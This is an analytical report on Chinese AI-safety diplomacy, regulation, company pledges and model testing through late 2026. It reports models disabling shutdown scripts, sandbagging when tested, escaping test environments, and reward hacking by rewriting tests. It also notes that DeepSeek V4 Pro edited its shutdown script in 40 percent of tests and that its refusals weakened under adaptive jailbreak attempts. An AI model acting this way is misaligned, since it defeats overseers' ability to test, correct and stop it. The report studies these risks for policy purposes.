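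Talks that continue while relations are calm reveal little about either side. China has suspended talks before when it was angry with Washington. It halted climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. In November 2026 it had a new grievance about AI, the technology under discussion.

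On November 6 He Lifeng told Bessent and Greer in a video call that China had "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that both sides still agreed to keep using the trade mechanism, the forum that had hosted the AI session. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips again. The changes also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had been a way around the earlier controls.

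Xi did not cancel the meeting, and on its eve he was still promoting cooperation on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). On November 19, three days after the new rules, he told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks. Beijing does not appear to have made that offer conditional on chips, which counts against the idea that China talks about AI safety only to get American hardware. In Geneva, by contrast, Chinese officials had mainly wanted to discuss export controls.

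But the test was easier than it looks. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week, and a public quarrel would have spoiled the event. He also wanted tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, walking out of it could have endangered them.

Beijing may also care less about buying American chips than it once did. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced China can buy, because it was building its own supply. Gewirtz described Chinese regulators blocking such purchases in the spring for fear of giving Washington leverage. Losing access to rented computing power abroad probably hurts Chinese developers more than losing access to these chips.

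The leaders' meeting and Xi's general offer to coordinate survived, but no November session has been confirmed, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the working talks continued or lapsed. If officials met after November 16 and discussed testing methods, that would be considerably better evidence than anything the leaders said.

### How much of this is America's doing?

Much of the history of the talks depended on who held power in Washington, though advocates and sceptics both tend to attribute it to Chinese choices. The Biden administration wanted talks, its successor dismissed them, and then one American company's model revived the idea within about a month. The dialogue could stop in 2025 and restart in 2026 without any change in Chinese policy.

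American conduct also limits what can be inferred from Beijing's answers. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That month he had dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Because Trump was not going to ask for mutual limits, even Chinese officials who wanted them would have had little reason to offer any, and those who didn't want them faced no pressure to agree.

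It is unfair to count the 2025 gap in talks as a Chinese refusal. China's acceptance of talks also does not prove that it would have accepted a more demanding proposal, since nobody made one. The periods that might count against Beijing are its initial reluctance to engage, the months after Geneva when it agreed to a second round without fixing a date, and the eighteen weeks after the May summit. For the last two, the public record does not show which side was responsible for the delay.

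### Verdict: partly fulfilled

Advocates were broadly right that China would talk. They were less successful when they predicted that talking would lead to something.

| Source | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | A highly productive discussion between leaders | Biden and Xi's San Francisco meeting led to Geneva, which produced no agreement | Partly fulfilled |
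| MIRI, April 2026 | China would respond well to an offer | China agreed to talks in May and to a channel in September | Fulfilled |
| Bessent, May 2026 | Talks within four to eight weeks | First session after about eighteen weeks | Not fulfilled |
| Concordia AI, May 2026 | The dialogue could lead to more substantive breakthroughs | An incident channel on paper | Partly fulfilled |
| Sheehan, July 2026 | Exchanges on testing are doable | No confirmed exchange | Not yet testable |

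MIRI's forecast came true, but if Gewirtz remembers the early approaches correctly, MIRI was too generous in saying that China had "consistently" signalled it was willing to engage. Sheehan's low expectations of a hotline still look reasonable, because nobody has yet shown that the channel works.

Concordia AI's hope was nearly fulfilled, even by the stricter version of the test. The September texts commit both governments to a new channel, and they match except for the different words for AI and the small discrepancy over the date. However, they don't name the office responsible.

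These results support the weakest version of the viable-partner thesis, that Beijing will talk. They are barely evidence for the stronger versions, because a government that wanted only status, information about American models or a calmer trade relationship would have accepted the same offers. China's willingness to keep talking after the November chip rules is slightly stronger evidence, because a government interested only in chips would have had less reason to continue. Its likelihood ratio is probably about 1.3, the same as the illustrative figure for founding a safety institution without powers, so someone who started at 50% should move up by only six or seven percentage points.

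## Do Chinese rules now cover catastrophic AI risks?

China can regulate its own companies without US consent, so its domestic rules are a clearer test of its intentions than the talks. Engagement advocates predicted that Chinese experts' worries would turn into policy. By December 2026, those worries had led to official guidance that grows more detailed each year, but no publicly known Chinese rule requires developers to test models for loss of control or for the ability to help with biological weapons.

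### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. The stated purpose of *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs compared that version to a "declaration" and the 2025 version to an "instruction manual", because TC260 had added more than 30 measures for developing, deploying, running and using AI.

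The treatment of loss of control has changed most. In 2024 TC260 presented it as a remote possibility, which Geopolitechs summarised as AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. In 2025 it added an appendix of principles, the first being that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer.

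By 2026 the committee was describing loss of control as something that had begun to happen. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. It called for "attention and vigilance" (translated from the Chinese) about whether this will outrun human foresight and control. It also cited industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into a real outside system to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

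The first version already covered the danger that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. The main change on weapons came in the second version, in 2025, when TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It was concerned that terrorists could get such knowledge from models that look up documents while answering. One of its remedies was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. That helps, but it wouldn't stop a model from finding the same material when it searches, which is the route TC260 had described.

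Version 3.0 has its own section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that people without technical skill can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide to attack a computer system because that helps it finish the task.

Sheehan and Singer called the 2025 version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, but they found its remedies unsatisfying. That version mostly asked for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. In 2026 TC260 acknowledged that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It listed these problems alongside complaints about closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can't easily audit. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a state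 television interview, version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct when people download and use open-source models, which restricts users but not what developers can release.

The framework is probably more than a diplomatic gesture. Sheehan and Singer thought the 2025 version was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the government released it at a domestic event and took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later. Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026, nine days before Xi arrived in Washington, but TC260 had released the earlier versions during the same annual cybersecurity week. The CAC's own data and technology centre helped draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

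Still, much of what this document covers under safety has nothing to do with catastrophe. TC260's list of AI's inherent risks includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and promises to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks in the same sentence of principles.

### From guidance to binding rule

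In China, a risk usually passes through several documents before a company has to do anything about it. TC260 describes the risk in the framework and plans standards to address it, which its working groups then draft. Some are practice guides, which TC260 can issue quickly. Others are national standards, most of them recommended and a few mandatory. Finally, a regulator or the legislature can make a binding rule.

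Voluntary guidance can have some force before that last step. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use when they oversee companies. A developer that needs the CAC to register its next chatbot therefore has good reason to follow it.

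The early steps can go quickly when the harm is already visible. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers or in the cloud, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned of security flaws on February 5, and the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March about malicious plug-ins and hidden instructions on web pages. Concordia AI reported that TC260 had drafted a practice guide by spring on installing, configuring, using and removing the software. The warnings and the guide concerned leaked data and hijacked accounts.

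Grading risks by severity has taken longer. TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading, and six months later the subject was still on its list of priorities. In September 2026 TC260 attached grading principles to version 3.0.

The table shows how far each catastrophic risk had travelled by early December 2026, with the labelling of AI-generated content for comparison.

| Risk | Guidance | Standards | Binding AI rule |
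|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Since 2024, much more detailed in 2026 | Agent standards in preparation | None known |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Since 2024, more detailed in 2025 | In an early testing draft, then left out of the first national draft | None known |
| Cyberattack | A section of its own in 2026 | Brief mention in the emergency-response guidelines | None known that requires tests for this ability |
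| Open-weight models | Since 2025, more detailed in 2026 | None known on dangerous releases | Existing rules largely exempt open-source release |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 2024 | Finished in 2025 | In force since 2025 |

Ordinary criminal law applies to anyone who uses AI to hack a bank or make a poison. But developers have no legal duty to check beforehand whether their models can help with such crimes, or to act on what they find.

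Loss of control may be the next catastrophic risk that Chinese rules address, because it overlaps with the safety of AI agents. TC260 has published a 90-page study of agents, which identifies 11 threats. Concordia AI found that the study dealt mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A rule that lets a user stop a shopping agent from spending money would be useful, and some of the same engineering might help with a more dangerous system. But such a rule wouldn't set out what a laboratory should do with a model that hides its abilities from testers.

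### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency guidelines

China revised its Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025 and added an article on AI, Article 20. In it, the state promises to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. The article is in the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and it describes what the government will do. Concordia AI concluded that it creates no new obligations for developers.

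The emergency-response guidelines that TC260 issued on September 22, 2025 are more practical. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four severity levels. A company should set up a response team, run drills, monitor its models, and report significant incidents to regulators. If something goes wrong, it may have to suspend the service or retrain the model.

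These guidelines mention neither loss of control nor help with biological weapons, even though the same committee had discussed loss of control at length in version 2.0 one week earlier. The grading system would also fit such dangers badly, because it measures the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss, and the social harm. An agent that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing more might score low on all three, though this could be the most serious incident the company had ever had.

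Concordia AI is more hopeful. It thinks response teams and reporting channels built for data leaks could later handle worse emergencies. That seems right, and the incident channel with Washington would depend on such reports. But TC260 could easily have added a paragraph on loss of control and did not.

### Warnings and draft laws

In September 2026, shortly before version 3.0 appeared, the CAC warned of the risks of loss of control and AI-enabled biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The CAC could extend its registration system to cover both risks, as Tse had suggested, but the warning did not do so.

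The World Internet Conference, an organisation with close ties to the CAC, went further in a report that proposed joint restrictions on using AI in fields related to weapons of mass destruction. It also proposed international emergency protocols, under which countries would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models once they identified a catastrophic risk (AI Safety in China). Chinese rules would cover catastrophic risks much more fully if the CAC wrote even half of these proposals into regulations.

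A general AI law could create such duties, but the government has not published a draft of one. In 2025, *AI Safety in China* saw "no rush" in the state's legislative plans. The existing drafts come from two overlapping groups of scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other centred on the China University of Political Science and Law.

Both groups turned to extreme risks in early 2026. The Academy's group outlined changes for the fourth version of its model law. Developers of foundation models would have to monitor and assess their systems and take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would apply to agents. The other group called for safety standards for frontier AI, early warning, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

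The lead drafters of both proposals published a 2025 article in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They praised Chinese regulation for exempting research and open-source release, but recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and asked Chinese developers for better evidence that their safety measures work. The state has not adopted any of these ideas, and Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts in October 2026.

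### What the binding rules cover instead

China has many binding AI rules, and most of them exist to control information. Sheehan and Singer call politically sensitive content the "core driver" of these rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The final 2025 versions of China's first national AI security standards still addressed current harms rather than frontier risks. In 2026, a regulation banned AI partners for minors. The ban is a reasonable response to a real social problem, and it shows that Beijing can make binding AI rules when it wants to.

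When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre named two weaknesses in current compliance work. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. He also wanted better coordination on data security and personal information. He mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control, though stronger guardrails would make it harder to get AI help with building a weapon.

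A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority for governance. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's policy community agrees on the need to act now, although the ranking isn't government policy, and someone can believe that a danger is enormous but not yet urgent. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials with that view will want good technical controls but see much less reason to stop building AI.

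This appears to be changing. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But in May a speaker on ChinaTalk had described Beijing as still undecided about AI safety, and one would expect an undecided government to write a framework that lists all kinds of risks with little ranking.

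### "Control, harness, govern"

Sheehan summarizes the Chinese approach to AI as "control, harness, govern". We can draw the most definite predictions from this by reading it as an order of priorities. In that reading, the Party first makes sure that a technology can't weaken its hold on information, then uses the technology for economic growth, and turns to the wider harms once the first two goals are reasonably secure.

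On this reading, the next binding rules are likely to address harms that officials can already see and to be compatible with rapid adoption. Agents are the obvious candidate, because companies want to sell them and users need some assurance that they won't empty a bank account. Rules on biological weapons or self-improvement are likely to come later, probably as extra items in the existing testing system. A rule that holds back China's best models is likely to come last, if at all.

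In 2026, China issued a binding rule on AI companions and did a great deal of work on agents. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is turning its principles into concrete rules for agents, to ensure that users keep the power to decide what an agent does. On catastrophic risks, Beijing issued guidance and warnings.

The formula is weak as a forecast because almost any rule can fit under one of its three words. Loss of control is an especially awkward case because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's, so a strict rule against it could count as "control" and arrive early. The formula would look wrong if Beijing accepted a large economic loss to prevent a danger with little political content, for example by forbidding the release of a popular model because it was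 too good at designing viruses. No published rule did this in 2026.

### Verdict: partly fulfilled

Expert concern has become policy in the form of guidance, but not a binding rule on any of the catastrophic risks. Ideas that Chinese scientists endorsed in open letters in 2024 now appear in guidance written under the country's main AI regulator. The clearest example is a model deceiving its testers, which the scientists in Beijing made one of their five red lines in March 2024 and TC260 described in detail in September 2026.

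Sheehan and Singer's forecast that China would turn guidance into binding standards "much faster" than the US has partly come true. It was right about content labelling, which was already in force when they wrote, but more than a year later China had not made binding standards from the passages on weapons and loss of control that they found notable. Tse's prediction that the framework would lead to specific guidelines "in the coming years" cannot be tested yet, though the work on agents is a start.

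The guidance is modest evidence for one version of the viable-partner thesis, that China reduces risks at home. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have published a vaguer document and would have had less reason to explain to its own ministries how models evade shutdown. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems generous enough, and would raise belief in this version from 50% to 60%.

The absence of binding rules is evidence against Beijing being concerned. Suppose a concerned government had a 30% chance of binding its developers on at least one catastrophic risk by now, and an unconcerned one had a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio for finding no such rule is then 0.7 to 0.9, or about 0.78, which brings the probability that Beijing is concerned back down to 54%. Like the earlier numbers, these chances are guesses. None of this evidence bears much on whether Beijing would accept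 mutual limits.

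## Have Chinese AI companies adopted safety frameworks and followed them?

Chinese developers could test their models for catastrophic risks without a binding rule. Most leading American companies do so under a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules that set out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them in a model. Chinese companies have signed several promises with similar aims. But as of early December 2026, none of the six large developers considered here appears to have published a framework.

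### The pledges

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

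Zhipu missed that deadline and still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The French signatory Mistral hasn't published a full framework either. American companies have a better record. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) shows frameworks from all five American companies it covers, though the institute couldn't tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put theirs into practice. Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments, so a company that breaks them risks only criticism from groups that track compliance.

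*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies. None is Chinese, though the list includes other non-American companies such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

In December 2024, 17 companies signed a domestic pledge from an industry alliance under CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and advance frontier safety research. AI Frontiers says the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, and it does cover similar subjects. The Carnegie Endowment hoped this common ground between Chinese and Western companies could become an informal route to international rules. But the pledge has no capability thresholds and no promise to stop work on a dangerous model, so a company could honour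 all of it and still release one.

CAICT's alliance and CnAISDA issued a revised version of the commitments in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, signatories now also promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, and to take part in international exchanges. The new text doesn't define the frontier risks, and it drops the original's references to agents and robots. Concordia AI counted five new signatories on top of the original 17. DeepSeek was absent from the second round, so that count is consistent only if the official list carried over companies that had signed just the first text. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents, led by the same alliance.

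CAICT follows up on the pledge only lightly. In March 2025 it began collecting examples of how companies carry out their promises, and by July it had posted summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal what any one company does. CAICT also tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu that July, according to ChinAI. Those were security tests of coding models, so they can't show whether a company has kept its promises on safety teams or frontier risks.

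### What the six developers have published

| Developer | Framework with capability thresholds | Stated response to crossing them | Reports showing use | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | None | None known | None known | Seoul signature; staged release of GLM-5.3, reported in September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None | None known | None known | Published work on reward hacking |
| Alibaba | None | None known | None known | Safety work by both its Qwen model team and its security team |
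| Moonshot | None known | None known | None known | Curbs on cyberattack help from its Kimi model, reported in October 2026 |
| ByteDance | None known | None known | None known | A new safety department |
| Tencent | None known | None known | None known | Domestic pledge of December 2024 |

The evidence is firmer for the first three companies, because the Future of Life Institute searched for their frameworks and found none. It didn't grade the other three. They are missing from METR's list, but the policies on that list date from 2025. The reaction to ByteDance's new department in October 2026 is better evidence that these three have nothing comparable. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) called the announcement "a rare public disclosure" of this kind of work by a major Chinese developer, which would be an odd description if ByteDance's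 competitors had already published thresholds.

Companies can do safety work without having a framework. All these companies test their chatbots for the regulator, and by Concordia AI's count half of the leading developers have published some safety results. But outsiders can't find safety rules written in advance, so they can't say whether a company has broken them.

Chinese companies' safety practices also matter outside China, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author thinks the American lead in AI is no more than a year, and so worries nearly as much about a catastrophe from Chinese AI as from American AI. The author calls the American companies' precautions "commendable but insufficient" but would worry somewhat less if Chinese companies merely matched them.

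### A Chinese framework without commercial users

China does have a detailed frontier safety framework, but a state-backed laboratory wrote it. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
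- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each risk, an assessor considers where people will use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would enable it. The same knowledge of chemistry is more worrying in a model that can order supplies and is open to anonymous users than in one that a hospital runs on its own computers.

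The framework then sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The Seoul signatories promised to write very similar rules for themselves.

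The lines are based on what Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the 45-degree law. On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, progress should follow the diagonal, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and most of the work goes into choosing the tests that define the lines.

The laboratory has kept using the framework. A technical report released with the framework assessed 18 models from several countries. Version 1.5 of that report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software from Britain's safety institute, which should make the results easier for foreign researchers to compare.

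No commercial developer is known to have adopted the framework. Shanghai AI Lab, which also develops models, does have one, but it isn't among the companies whose models hundreds of millions of people use.

### The Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence through June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about against absolute standards. The institute averaged their grades and gave no indicator a fixed weight.

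| Area | Anthropic | Zhipu | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- |

Anthropic had the best overall grade of the nine. Zhipu and DeepSeek both scored worse than in the winter 2025 edition, when each got a D, while Alibaba's grade didn't change. The three Chinese companies did worst in testing for dangerous capabilities and planning for extreme risks, the areas that matter most to the viable-partner thesis. They did better on current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks. Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta's D- in that category.

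The index could be unfair to companies that answer mainly to a state. Companies score higher for publishing documents, but Chinese developers give much of their paperwork privately to the CAC. Some indicators record whether a company reports to a G7 process or has signed the EU's code of practice, which are less natural steps for a company in Beijing than for one in California. Alibaba and DeepSeek also didn't return the institute's survey, so the experts saw only public information about them.

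The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation in each area. One of the seven experts, Zeng Yi, runs a safety institute in Beijing and helps lead CnAISDA. The correction may have raised the grades. The institute says each Chinese company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and Zhipu and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks although neither has one. The private filings probably wouldn't have changed the F grades for risk assessment, because Chinese rules don't require tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

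Having a framework is also a less reliable sign of safety than it may seem. xAI has one but still scored below Zhipu and Alibaba overall, partly because its framework doesn't tie crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally near a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Chinese executives who thought such documents were mostly for show could cite these changes as some evidence for their view.

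### Do compliance duties crowd out voluntary testing?

Sheehan explains the gap by saying that compliance work leaves Chinese companies with little interest in voluntary tests. American laboratories, by contrast, put so much energy into voluntary testing because their government had asked little of them, he told ChinaTalk.

China's AI rules place a real burden on companies. More than 6,000 companies are on the government's list of approved AI providers, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and vendors sell help with the filing. The developers whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai in July 2026 found the existing rules burdensome. They generally treated safety as an obligation to the government, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

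But cost alone can't explain much at the largest companies. If small firms can hire a vendor to get through registration, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford both registration and a team of biologists. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American companies published or expanded their frameworks as deadlines under US and EU law approached, which suggests that regulation doesn't have to displace this work. Companies seem to produce frameworks when rules require them, and China's rules require other things. According to AI Safety in China's summary of a CAICT report, Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

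So Sheehan is probably right that regulation shapes what Chinese companies do, but more because it defines what counts as safety than because it exhausts them. The institute's reviewers were harsher and called leaving the matter to the government "complete passivity".

Chinese developers may also be less afraid. Sheehan told ChinaTalk, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them and so think quickly of AI-made bioweapons, whereas Chinese officials worry more about the United States. Julian Gewirtz disagreed, because he thinks the Party plans for the worst more than any other regime he knows. He attributed its relative lack of concern about such weapons to assumptions about how much AI adds to what people can already do. On his account, a convincing demonstration could change minds in Beijing fairly fast.

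*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) is more critical of the same rules. Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls China's AI governance "an instrument of political control" rather than safety in the Western sense. He also argues that no Chinese company can refuse a request from the Party. If he is right, the missing frameworks are stronger evidence of Beijing's priorities than missing American frameworks would be of Washington's. CAICT, a state body, helped revise the domestic pledge and could have written thresholds into it.

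### ByteDance and DeepSeek in October 2026

The best evidence that companies are starting to act on their own comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On October 13, Chinese media reported an internal email announcing a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness inside Seed, the unit that builds ByteDance's models. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) says the department will work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will also write specifications for how models should behave, build safety evaluations and monitor risks. The Paper, a Chinese newspaper, called it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory, but that is true only if one excludes Shanghai AI Lab, which has a safety centre.

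Seed said it would seek independent testing. It also advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so providing that much computing power would be a real sacrifice, which makes the promise the most interesting part of the announcement as a costly signal. Outsiders cannot yet check whether Seed has kept it.

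Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) reports that ByteDance will form the department partly by moving in its existing Responsible AI team and part of its chat team. The head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed and is therefore also responsible for finishing its models. Neither report says whether Yan can delay a release. ByteDance had set up another unit with "safety" in its name two months earlier, but TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes that unit's work as mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data.

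Seed was open about its commercial motive, saying in its recruitment post that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. That motive makes the department more likely to last because it doesn't depend on goodwill, but ByteDance might have created the department even if the Chinese government had never mentioned catastrophic risks.

DeepSeek's contribution is technical work on reducing reward hacking in its agents, which it published and Concordia AI covered in the same month. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing the task. For example, an agent that is rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. This matters for loss of control because an agent that reward hacks may also break out of a test environment to raise its score, a danger TC260 had warned of a month earlier.

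DeepSeek would have had good reason to do this work anyway, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its results. Publishing the method still helps other developers, including foreign ones, and is roughly the kind of exchange that Sheehan's plan for safety in parallel depends on. But the published method doesn't cover which abilities would lead DeepSeek to hold back a model.

### Verdict: not fulfilled

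Chinese companies have not adopted frontier safety frameworks, and Zhipu has broken an explicit promise to publish one. Singer's claim of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers has proved partly right. Both groups signed similarly worded commitments, and some Chinese companies have since built teams or published research on safety, but they have not set thresholds as the American companies have. Tse and Sheehan expected Chinese companies to mostly wait for regulators, and they have so far been largely right, though ByteDance may become the first important exception.

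Most of this is weak evidence for or against the viable-partner thesis, because that thesis is about the government. The missing frameworks count slightly against the idea that Beijing is reducing catastrophic risks at home, but they follow largely from the missing binding rules, so giving both full weight would count one decision twice. ByteDance had obvious commercial reasons to create its department, and would have been about as likely to do so under an unconcerned government. The estimate for action at home should therefore stay close to the 54% reached after considering the domestic rules. It should rise if the CAC or CAICT told developers to adopt something like the Shanghai framework, because the text already exists and only an instruction is missing.

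## How do Chinese models fare in safety tests, and are dangerous ones held back?

A company can build a safe model without publishing a framework, so test results are a better guide to how dangerous a model is than company documents. By autumn 2026 the best Chinese models could help with serious cyberattacks, and attackers could defeat their safeguards fairly easily. Chinese developers still let anyone download several of the strongest ones. Zhipu held one back for two weeks in August for extra safety checks. In October Beijing announced draft export controls on AI, but they seem meant mainly to protect Chinese technology.

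### How Concordia AI's risk monitor works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

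Concordia gives each model two scores in each area. The capability score measures what the model could help someone do, such as exploit a software flaw or work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The safety score measures how the model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests even when someone tries to trick it. For loss of control, Concordia also tests honesty, because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. A risk index combines the two scores and is highest for models that are very capable and poorly protected.

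DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a good example because Concordia AI has tested it in detail. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which appeared in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, the two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings.

Concordia found that the model can help people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology tests and could help troubleshoot laboratory work. Its safety score fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their attempts to get around its refusals. Adding guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, restored between 18 and 47 points.

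A simplified index shows how much this matters. Suppose it multiplies a model's capability score by the share of safety points the model fails to earn. Concordia's index may weight the scores differently, and the starting scores (60 for capability and 90 for safety) are made up. The 50 points lost under attack and the 30 points guardrails restore are within the ranges Concordia measured.

| Situation | Capability | Safety | Calculation | Risk index |
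|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 60 | 90 | 60 × 0.1 | 6 |
| Determined attack, no guardrails | 60 | 40 | 60 × 0.6 | 36 |
| Determined attack, with guardrails | 60 | 70 | 60 × 0.3 | 18 |

The model has the same abilities in all three rows, but its index is six times as high when someone attacks it and it has no guardrails. DeepSeek can run guardrails on its own service, but people who download an open-weight model can leave them out. A reassuring score for the service may therefore be little evidence that a downloaded copy is safe.

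Concordia's most worrying result on loss of control came from tests in which the model could edit the script meant to shut it down. The model rewrote the script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so it might behave differently in real use. Concordia also found that the model had little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over a long period.

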